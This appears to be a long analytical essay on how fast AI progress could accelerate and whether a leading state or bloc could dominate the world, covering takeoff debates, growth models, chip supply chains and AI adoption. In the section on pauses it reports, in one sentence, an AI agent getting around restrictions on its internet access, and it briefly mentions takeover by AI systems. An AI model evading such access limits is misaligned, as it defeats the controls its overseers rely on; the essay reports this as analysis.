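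Kokotajlo later decided that he had made a serious mistake in his argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). If everybody innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay one year ahead.

He compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

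If capability doubles every 12 months, a leader who is 12 months ahead is twice as capable as its rival. If progress becomes ten times faster and the lead stays at 12 months, the leader becomes 1,024 times as capable. If the lead instead shrinks to 1.2 months, the leader is still twice as capable, so the faster takeoff has given it no extra advantage.

So the dispute is largely about where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo now thinks that sharing progress among many projects works strongly and automatically against a decisive advantage. But he still thinks a corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain such an advantage. He also expects spying and leaks to speed up less than AI progress does, although he isn't sure this is enough to offset the shrinking lead.

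Christiano also partly agrees with Kokotajlo, who quotes him as accepting that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily. Christiano's doubts were about smaller actors such as companies. A totalitarian state with a large AI industry is a major power, so even on Christiano's view, a slow takeoff doesn't rule out global domination.

But a state that cuts itself off to keep its research secret might protect its lead and end up with a slower takeoff. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, sharing improvements across organisations can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is. Staying open might therefore speed up the leader's progress, but it would speed up its rivals' progress too. So a forecaster can't simply combine the longest plausible lead with the fastest plausible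 takeoff.

A takeoff can also start gradually and finish quickly. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Other countries would have several years of warning, but perhaps only months to respond to the most dangerous part.

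### Software, chip technology and chip production

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion by what AI can improve. These differences affect how fast each could go and how many countries it would involve.

| Kind of explosion | What AI improves | What slows it down | How widely power would probably spread |
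|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and code | Computing power for experiments, and the time that training takes | Least: one company or government with enough chips could do it alone |
| Chip technology | Software and the design of chips | Testing new designs and adapting factories to make them | Further: the firms and countries that make advanced chips would have a say |
| Chip production | Software, chip design and the number of chips | Building factories, power stations and robots | Furthest: countries with large industrial capacity would matter, including some without the best AI |

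Software is the quickest of the three because a developer can start using an improved system to develop the next one almost immediately. Chan and colleagues contrast this with hardware, where improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. A software explosion therefore also needs the fewest partners, so a state that wanted to dominate the world would do best with one, provided that it already had the chips.

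If progress required new chips, a leading state that depended on foreign suppliers would be in a weaker position. The countries that make chips and chipmaking machines could refuse to sell, or demand access to the resulting AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the important parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries for this reason. Suppliers would lose this leverage if a single country could produce everything itself, and that country might also outgrow the rest of the world economically.

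One kind of explosion could lead to another. A state might use a software explosion to design better chips and then to automate the factories that make them. Its advantage could then last longer than its original lead of a few months. But each step would take longer than the last and give rivals more time to catch up, buy the technology or interfere.

### How fast AI research is accelerating in late 2026

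METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. According to Chan and colleagues, this horizon at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent trend continued, by mid-2028 AI systems could complete projects that take people several months.

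However, the newest systems score above 16 hours, where METR regards measurements with its current tasks as unreliable, so its figures can't show whether progress sped up further during 2026. The figures also measure how capable the systems are, not how much faster research goes when people use them.

Anthropic tracks the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider assumptions about slower AI development if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's measure isn't quite the same, but if its share kept rising at that rate, it would pass 50% within months.

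The share of research work that AI does differs from the speedup it provides. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to eliminate half of the total time. AI also helps people with the remaining work, so the actual speedup could be greater, but we can't calculate how much greater from the 26% figure.

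Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate the strength of the feedback itself. They ask whether AI progress would go on accelerating if computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing. To answer this, they multiply three quantities:

- how much additional research effort improves algorithms
- how much more capable AI adds to research effort
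- how much better algorithms raise AI capability.

Each of these is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If their product is above 1, progress feeds on itself and accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first quantity at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, so progress accelerates only if the contribution of AI to research exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In practice, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score, would have to make research about 15% more productive.

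The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers say that a recent Claude model makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. At 15% a point, they would be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think each new point now raises productivity more than earlier points did. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration hasn't started but could start soon.

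Chan and colleagues look at a later stage, when AI does all of the research. They use *r*, the returns to research effort, which compares the benefit of having more researchers with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at a constant rate if it equals 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. They use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those levels, and without other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

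This forecast is very sensitive to *r*. The first of Cunningham's three quantities measures nearly the same thing as *r*, though it counts computing power as well as labour, and Cunningham sets it to 1. In Chan's model, an *r* of 1 would mean no acceleration even after full automation. Ho and Whitfill's uncertainty range also extends below 1 in two of the three areas, in one case to as low as 0.38. The evidence is therefore compatible with a takeoff that lasts months and with one that never speeds up by itself.

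Of the possible bottlenecks, computing power matters most for the distribution of power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly when developers train very large models. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either computing power or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. With computing power at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. In this case, a country with brilliant AI researchers but few chips would stop improving, and a rival with more chips could overtake it.

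Training time and data also limit how fast AI can improve. Some training runs take three months or longer, and human-written data from the internet is growing too slowly to support the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers can partly avoid both problems by improving existing models and letting AI learn from its own attempts at tasks with answers that are easy to check. Learning from its own attempts works well for code and mathematics, so Cunningham and colleagues consider it more likely that progress will first accelerate in such narrow areas than across the whole economy. A narrow acceleration could help a state break into computer networks long before it helped the state build an army.

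Forecasters disagree about how likely AI progress is to accelerate. In a small study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different event, and a system that could build its successor wouldn't necessarily do so much faster than people.

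The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, is more confident. Its November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### Speed as a choice

Takeoff speed also depends on what companies and governments decide to do. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent got around the restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

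These pauses show that companies can stop some of their work despite commercial competition, without waiting for all the others to do the same. The pauses are much weaker evidence about what a government would do if it thought a hostile state was about to overtake it. If a developer with a four-month lead stopped completely while its rival continued, it would lose an eighth of its lead in two weeks and be two months behind after six months.

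If everyone stopped together, nobody would lose their lead, so proposals for slowing down usually involve more than one country. One plan, "AI 2040", which Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast, would have the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to prevent a race. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, and tools to check that companies and countries obey them. They also warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow down every company except the one it favours, which would make it easier for a small group to take control.

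Public opposition can slow AI development without any agreement. Cunningham and colleagues note that local resistance led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. A totalitarian government could ignore or suppress such protests. If AI progress depends heavily on new data centres, public opposition might slow takeoff overall while giving such a government time to catch up.

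## Whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country could also gain power over all the others by growing until their economies were tiny by comparison. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could do this without attacking anyone, but only if it worked hard to stop others from copying its technology. He calls the argument speculative, and he leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent it.

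### Why accelerating growth favours the largest economy

Economies that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. If one country produces twice as much as another and both double their output every 30 years, it will still produce twice as much in a century. Davidson thinks AI would make growth accelerate instead. At present, a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, because people take decades to grow up. Once machines can do all physical and mental work, a country can spend its extra output on more machines, which will produce the output to pay for still more.

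He illustrates accelerating growth with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time in years, and *k* is the strength of the feedback from output to growth. Each country's growth rate is *k* times its current output, so the larger country always grows faster. The results below assume that *k* is 0.01 and that two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

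| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio | Ratio if both grew at the same steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 2 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 2 |

Under the equation, the larger country's output becomes infinite in year 50. That can't happen, so the equation can only describe growth until materials, energy or new ideas run short.

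If a smaller country follows exactly the same growth path as a larger one, 50 years later, the delay stays constant but the ratio between their economies rises as growth speeds up. Similarly, a four-month lead in AI gives a larger advantage when capability doubles faster. In Davidson's example, one country's economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3%. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

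The argument depends on growth accelerating a great deal, which has some historical support. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that growth in world output has sped up considerably over the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, higher output supported a larger population, and more people had more ideas. The link broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. AI could restore the link by letting a country manufacture labour. But Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If they are right, the ratio in the example stays close to 2 and the rest of the argument fails.

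### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation treats each country as a closed economy. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so Davidson thinks the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded with each other but not with the United States, the starting outputs would be 3 for them and 1 for the United States. With the same *k*, their combined economy would be 21 times as large as the US economy after 30 years.

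A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. It could then refuse to trade and still pull ahead, so it could demand trade terms that preserved its lead.

Davidson thinks AI could raise the leading country's share of world output above half. Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the United States grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world, its share would rise from 25% to about 73%. China's would rise from 20% to two thirds. The comparison is generous to the leader, because Britain took four centuries and still ended with less than a tenth of world output. Growing eightfold relative to everyone else is also much easier from 1% than from 25%, since a small country's market abroad is far larger relative to its own economy.

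A bloc of countries could produce more than half of world output sooner than a single country could. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5%, but they would lose that majority if Australia alone left.

No country can make everything it needs, however. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and many other steps in chip production depend on a few firms in different countries. A leader that stopped trading would have to recreate all of this. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output and could still outgrow the others. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, and that a leader might accept a few weeks or months of slower growth in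 exchange for permanent dominance.

The example depends on everyone losing the same share of output. Suppose instead that the leader has 60% of world output and the other countries have the chipmaking machines. If the leader's output falls to a third of its previous level while theirs falls by only half, each side is left with 20% of the original world output, and the leader has lost its majority. A state that depends on foreign suppliers for the equipment behind its growth might therefore need much more than half of world output before it could safely cut itself off.

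### Copying

Davidson finds the third objection, technological diffusion, much more convincing. A leading country has to discover new technologies, but other countries can copy them, which is partly how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. He cites the recent example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. Even a public announcement can help rivals. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance rose as the model used more computing power to answer a question, which made similar systems much easier to build.

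Trade would spread the technology further. An American company with very capable AI could earn a lot by selling its services to German manufacturers, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. The AI would show German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already had. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. If several American companies competed for the work, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit.

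Each sale of American technology abroad benefits the two companies involved but also teaches the buyer's country something about the technology. Neither company has a reason to care about that, so the American government would have to ban the sales to prevent it. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies, but thinks it might if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy. An American-led bloc might also ban sales to authoritarian countries by extending its existing export controls on AI chips, or a Chinese-led bloc might ban sales to everyone else.

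A totalitarian state would find it easier than a democracy to ban its companies from selling abroad, but it would lose the same foreign factories and customers. If China kept its best AI at home, for instance, it would give up the income and influence that exporting it might bring.

### A dangerous precedent

Davidson's last objection is that some members of a winning bloc might later be outgrown by the others. If 51 out of a hundred people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the first bloc.

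He doesn't find this objection very persuasive. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, its members might use AI to make promises they couldn't break, or they might take the risk. The simplest reply applies to a single country, whose government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. The objection should therefore apply more strongly to an alliance of autocracies than to one large autocracy, particularly if most members are much weaker than the strongest one.

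Even if a country outgrew the rest of the world despite all four objections, it might lose its advantage once it reached the limits of technology and other countries caught up. The Forethought article suggests that it could make its position permanent by taking control of resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system and keep that share after others had copied all its technology. The rest of the world would still have to let it make that claim.

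### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo disagreed in a comment on the article. He thought a country far enough ahead in an intelligence explosion wouldn't need a special effort to block diffusion, because copying and spying would still happen at human speed. If the leader's technology improved 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still need months to take a new product apart, understand it and build their own version, and by then the product would be obsolete. Spies would also have fewer people to recruit, since AI systems would be doing the secret research.

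Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI as well. If AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, because copiers start with clues. He also thought that countries learn much more from products and publications than from spying.

Kokotajlo and Davidson turned out to be imagining different situations. Kokotajlo was imagining several months in which only one country had superintelligence, while Davidson assumed that other countries had slightly worse AI of their own or could buy access to the leader's. After they cleared this up, Davidson accepted that a six-month lead in an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027* could well make copying too slow. Kokotajlo accepted that other countries might nearly catch up if the software explosion ended and industrial growth then took many years, though he didn't expect this to happen.

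The remaining disagreement is mostly about how quickly a leader could build factories and robots. Suppose a country has 20% of the world's physical capital (its machines, buildings and infrastructure) and a six-month lead in AI. Even if nobody else builds anything during that time, the country must quadruple its capital to match the other 80%, which means doubling it every three months. Davidson estimates one doubling a year in the period just after AGI, which would raise the country's share to only about 26% after six months.

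Davidson later decided that the end of the software explosion was a better starting point than AGI. Starting there makes faster doublings more plausible. Kokotajlo went much further, suggesting that even Israel might outgrow the world with a six-month lead, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. To outgrow the world in that time, a country with 0.5% of the world's capital would have to double it about every 24 days. Kokotajlo conceded that a small country would soon lose its lead to an America with ten times its computing power.

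Companies such as ASML could slow the leader down too. If the leader offered ASML a bad deal, ASML could wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligent system would find a way around this, for example by hiring ASML's staff or paying its suppliers more. Davidson replied that ASML had built up its equipment from many years of its suppliers' output, so even a much more efficient company would need months to replace it.

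### The RAND model

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, so it can't show how much copying would stop a leader. Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) combines growth and copying in a model of a leader and a follower. It defines decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which an early lead widens by itself and the follower can no longer catch up.

The model tracks three gaps between the two economies:

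- **Technology:** how much better the leader's AI is.
- **Deployment:** how much more the leader uses AI in its economy, which is the same thing as adoption.
- **Hardware:** how much more computing infrastructure the leader has.

Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means the leader and follower are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The leader begins with a temporary advantage in all three. Better technology encourages wider deployment, which produces data and experience that improve the technology. Better technology and wider deployment also raise the leader's income, which pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies, invests and catches up.

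Sytsma represents these forces with the following parameters. The last column gives his values for a case that he calls the "stable gap".

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations | Stable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 |
| λz | How the deployment gap changes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 |
| λh | How the hardware gap changes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 |
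| β | How much wider deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens deployment | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| μ | How much higher income expands hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 |

A negative λ means a gap tends to close. At −0.15, the gap would halve in a little under five years if nothing else sustained it. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. In that case, the lead widens in the long run for any values of the other parameters within these ranges.

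If λx is negative, the outcome depends on whether the leader has enough hardware to deploy all the AI it wants to use. With plenty of hardware, which economists call slack, the lead widens by itself if

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop between technology and deployment, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. In the stable gap case, the left side is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the right side is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the lead would widen.

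A technology gap of 1 adds 0.4 a year to the deployment gap, which loses 15% of its size each year and so settles at about 2.7. At that size, the deployment gap adds about 0.53 a year to the technology gap. Copying removes only 0.15, so the technology gap grows.

If hardware is scarce, or binding, the leader can't deploy more AI than its computers can run. A different loop then matters, in which income pays for hardware and hardware allows more deployment. When investment responds quickly to new opportunities, the lead widens if

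βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In the stable gap case, the left side is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and the right side is −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015. The left side is smaller, so the lead shrinks. A technology gap of 1 now sustains a hardware gap of only 0.5. That hardware gap adds 0.1 a year to the technology gap, while copying removes 0.15.

The gap would close slowly, though, and would eventually take more than 30 years to halve. A small increase in μ, from 0.05 to just above 0.064, would make the lead start to widen instead. Sytsma sets μ to roughly match the share of national output that a country puts into additional AI infrastructure each year, so this is a rise from about 5% to 6.5%. A government that can direct its whole economy might manage that more easily than one that has to justify it to voters.

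When hardware is plentiful, slow investment only delays the widening of the income gap. The technology gap still grows in the same way, so the follower still falls behind. When hardware is scarce and investment is slow, the condition is more complicated because past income continues to affect the economy for years.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years and drew the uncertain parameters at random from their ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and let investment respond either quickly or slowly. Averaged over all these combinations, the results were:

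| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The lead eventually disappears | 21% |
| The lead tends to widen, but the income gap is below 100-fold after 20 years | 28% |
| The income gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years | 51% |

A decisive economic advantage in Sytsma's sense can be very modest at first. In the middle group of runs, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years. Many factors the model leaves out could change the outcome before such a leader dominated anyone.

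A longer head start had little effect on whether the lead eventually disappeared, but it made extreme gaps more common. With fast investment, the gap reached 100-fold in 45.8% of runs with a 3-month head start and 62.0% of runs with a 24-month head start.

To reach a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In an earlier model, from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), economies in which AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce grow at least 25 percentage points a year faster by 2045 than economies that use AI only as a tool. But a rival that automated its own research a few months after the leader would be in a much better position than those slower economies.

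Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion, and these runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap. The other 82 runs usually took longer. The loop between income and hardware caused the gap in 80 of them. The loop between technology and deployment caused it by itself in only two, because a leader that deploys AI more and more widely usually runs short of hardware.

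Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One option was what he calls full-stack denial, which combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the leader's supply chains and infrastructure. A strong version prevented a 100-fold gap in 11.5% of the runs with an intelligence explosion and 92.8% of the others. A strong effort to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented it in 0.8% and 19.3%, respectively. Denial worked better when it began earlier, and strong denial succeeded in about a quarter of the runs with an intelligence explosion if the follower acted soon enough.

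These success rates depend on how powerful Sytsma assumed the policies would be. Strong denial, for example, lowers λx by 0.06. Positive values of λx go up to 0.5, so this turns only about one in eight of them negative. A stronger policy would have prevented more of the extreme cases, though it isn't clear that any government could carry one out. The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs.

This strategy also requires the follower to have something it can withhold from the leader, so it would do little against a leader that makes its own chips. The leader could also use similar controls on the follower, which Davidson thinks is the most likely way for a leader to outgrow the rest of the world.

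### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma chose wide ranges to explore what could happen, and he warns that the results aren't forecasts. The 51% figure therefore isn't a leader's chance of becoming 100 times as rich as its rival. The range for λx is especially important because values above zero produce an intelligence explosion. He draws λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5% of draws contain an explosion by construction.

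This means about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have included an explosion. About 78% of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. Readers who think an explosion is less likely can weight these two rates by a lower probability.

| Share of runs with an intelligence explosion | Runs that reach a 100-fold gap | Share of those runs that include an explosion |
|---|---|---|
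| 62.5%, as in the simulations | 51% | 96% |
| 20% | 20% | 78% |
| 5% | 9% | 43% |

Even the finding that nearly all extreme outcomes involve an intelligence explosion depends on how often one occurs. If one occurs 5% of the time, most extreme outcomes happen without it.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also quite arbitrary. Sytsma obtains it by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress affects the technology gap, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speedup after others have copied the rest. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2, and an explosion would occur in only about 40% of draws.

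His calculation also doesn't justify how he uses this figure. It gives a fixed amount by which the leader pulls ahead each year, but in the model λx multiplies the existing gap, so a leader that is twice as far ahead on the logarithmic scale pulls away twice as fast. This is a much stronger assumption than a fixed gain each year.

The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for either and lets both vary from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25. When λx is negative, λxλz cannot exceed 0.108. Most draws would therefore diverge with plentiful hardware even without an intelligence explosion. Better evidence about how much companies improve their AI by deploying it could change the results a great deal.

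The model also keeps every parameter constant for 20 years. A follower might copy faster as the gap grew, because it would have more to gain from each technology. Sytsma notes that this could stop the gap from growing without limit, although it might still become very large. He doesn't model alliances, and he assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and always does what its operators want. No choice of parameters can represent a takeover by AI systems, which would end the contest between the two economies.

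### From a large economy to world domination

Sytsma's model does not imply that the leading country would be totalitarian or want to rule others. He describes a decisive economic advantage as a capacity for dominance, separate from the intent to use it, and leaves open whether it would lead to military or political control. Estimating the probability of global domination therefore also requires estimating how likely the leader is to seek it and how likely the economic advantage is to produce that control.

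The equations compare output per person, so a small country can be far ahead in the model without having a large economy. If a country of 10 million people became 100 times as productive per person as a country of 1.4 billion, its total output would still be smaller.

Nuclear weapons could also deter a leading country with a much larger economy. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate Russian policy.

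A government doesn't need a large economy to entrench itself at home. If copying is slow, a poor dictatorship might fall far behind other countries and still keep control. North Korea's government has stayed in power while income per person in South Korea has risen to more than twenty times the North's.

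## How quickly other countries adopt AI

To keep up with the leader, a country needs to know how to build AI systems. It also needs the weights of a good model (the numbers that training produces), enough computing power to run it, and organisations that use it. Growth models such as Sytsma's reduce these requirements to a few rates of catching up, but in practice the delays in meeting each one are very different.

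| What spreads | How other countries get it | What slows it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of methods | Publications, staff who change jobs, study of released products | Secrecy and restricted access | Months, or days after publication |
| Model weights | Open release or theft | Security, and developers who keep their models closed | Hours after a release or theft |
| Computing power | Buying chips, or renting them in someone else's data centre | Chip supply, export rules, electricity and construction | 18 to 24 months for a large data centre |
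| Use in the economy and the state | Purchases and training by companies, ministries, armies and police forces | Money, skills, infrastructure and habit | Years to decades |

### Methods and weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can download in a little over two hours. The developer can't take the weights back afterwards. If nobody releases or steals the weights, other countries have to train their own models, and their delay depends partly on how much they know about the leader's methods.

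Much of that knowledge comes from watching the leader's products. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that developers elsewhere can see what the newest models do well, guess where the leader concentrated its training, and aim for the same results. They can also train their own models on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation.

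Leicht expects the four-month gap between the best closed models and openly released ones to grow, because the leading American companies have more computing power than their followers and use their best models to develop better ones. They also have good reasons to stop competitors from doing the same. He points out that Anthropic limited the use of its Fable model for research on the most advanced models.

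Leicht is probably right that secrecy will slow followers down, since nobody can distil a model they can't use. It is less certain that leaders will extend their lead by using their own AI. That depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the evidence is still mixed.

### Restricted access to the strongest models

Governments can also stop companies from selling a finished model abroad. When Leicht gave his interview, Fable wasn't available in any country, because the US government feared that users would get around its safeguards and use it for hacking. His interviewer, Tom Reed, cited a Wired report that one cause of the restriction was Anthropic's decision to give SK Telecom, a South Korean company, access to another of its models, Mythos. American officials alleged that SK Telecom had ties to China. Anthropic released an updated model, Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

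Leicht thought people were drawing the wrong lesson from this episode, because American customers had lost access too. He was more worried that the United States might let American companies use a model but deny it to foreign ones. American companies would then have months to develop products and make discoveries before foreign competitors had the same tools.

He thinks allies can realistically negotiate for the same access as ordinary American customers. It would be harder for them to join a restricted programme such as Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares Mythos with selected organisations. Their companies would have to meet security standards, which would probably include limits on ties to China.

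Such restrictions limit a country's ability to compete with the leading country much more than they limit a dictator's ability to watch his own population, because matching faces to identity cards doesn't require the best AI model.

### Computing power and what middle powers can offer

Computing power is much more concentrated than AI use. In a 2025 study for the research group Epoch AI, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States hosted about 75% of the AI supercomputer capacity in their dataset, China about 15%, and all other countries about 10%. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, so these shares are approximate.

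A country also doesn't necessarily control the data centres on its territory. Microsoft, for example, is behind a large data centre project in Norway. In an emergency the Norwegian government might seize the building, but it would still need model weights, engineers and replacement chips.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht's preferred option for countries in a weak position, meaning those other than the United States and China, is to trade computing power for access to AI models. A country would let an American AI company build a data centre of about one gigawatt within one to two years, and the company would promise to sell the country the same models it sells to American customers.

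Leicht would rather countries made these deals with companies than with the US government. The United Kingdom signed a technology agreement with the United States, but American negotiators later brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI withdrew part of its planned investment. A company with expensive data centres abroad would have a reason to lobby Washington against export restrictions. This approach only works if the leading country's companies can argue with their government.

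Other countries also have things that AI companies need. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, South Korea makes advanced memory chips, and several European and Asian countries have factories that could build what AI systems design. Leicht recommends that governments stop foreign investors from buying these factories cheaply before their owners realise how valuable they could become. He accepts that the bargaining would remain unequal, because the United States could cut off a smaller country with much less harm to itself.

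The most ambitious option is for a group of democracies to build a frontier model together, though Leicht doesn't expect this to happen. He estimates that it would require about three million of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and cost $500 billion over four years, or at least $100 billion more if the group waited six months. The group would need American chips, and at first probably American coding tools, to compete with American AI.

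Global domination could remain possible even if hundreds of millions more people start using AI, because very few countries might be able to build systems comparable to the leader's. The other countries would also lose their bargaining power if the leader no longer needed their machines and factories.

### Use in the economy and the state

New technologies have usually taken a long time to spread. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after they were invented. Countries adopted newer technologies sooner. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries got the internet only about six years after rich ones. But they also found that countries increasingly differed in how intensively they used a technology once they had it.

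Low wages can explain part of the delay. Suppose a machine that does one worker's job costs $40,000 a year, and its cost halves every three years. An employer who pays a worker $40,000 a year can switch now, but one who pays $4,000 has to wait until the machine costs a tenth as much, which takes about 3.3 halvings, or ten years.

A poor country's police might use AI long before its farms and factories do, because a dictator could pay ten times a policeman's wage for a machine that will never join a coup. The economic evidence on adoption may therefore be a poor guide to how soon a regime can entrench itself at home.

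At least in a slow takeoff, how broadly a country uses AI is a better guide to its power than whether it invented the technology. Jeffrey Ding argues for the importance of broad use from cases such as the rise of the United States before the First World War. Germany led in chemistry, but the United States was better at training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and standardised parts through many industries.

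Microsoft ranks the United States 21st in the world for AI use, at 33.0% of the working-age population, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses*. The United Arab Emirates ranked first in the same quarter, at 73.3%. These figures measure how many people use AI, not what they achieve with it, so the higher rate doesn't make the Emirates a greater AI power than the United States.

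Microsoft's estimates count people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once during the period, according to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The company gets the data from its own software and adjusts them for differences in devices, internet access and population. The table also includes the second-quarter results from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

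| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Difference in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

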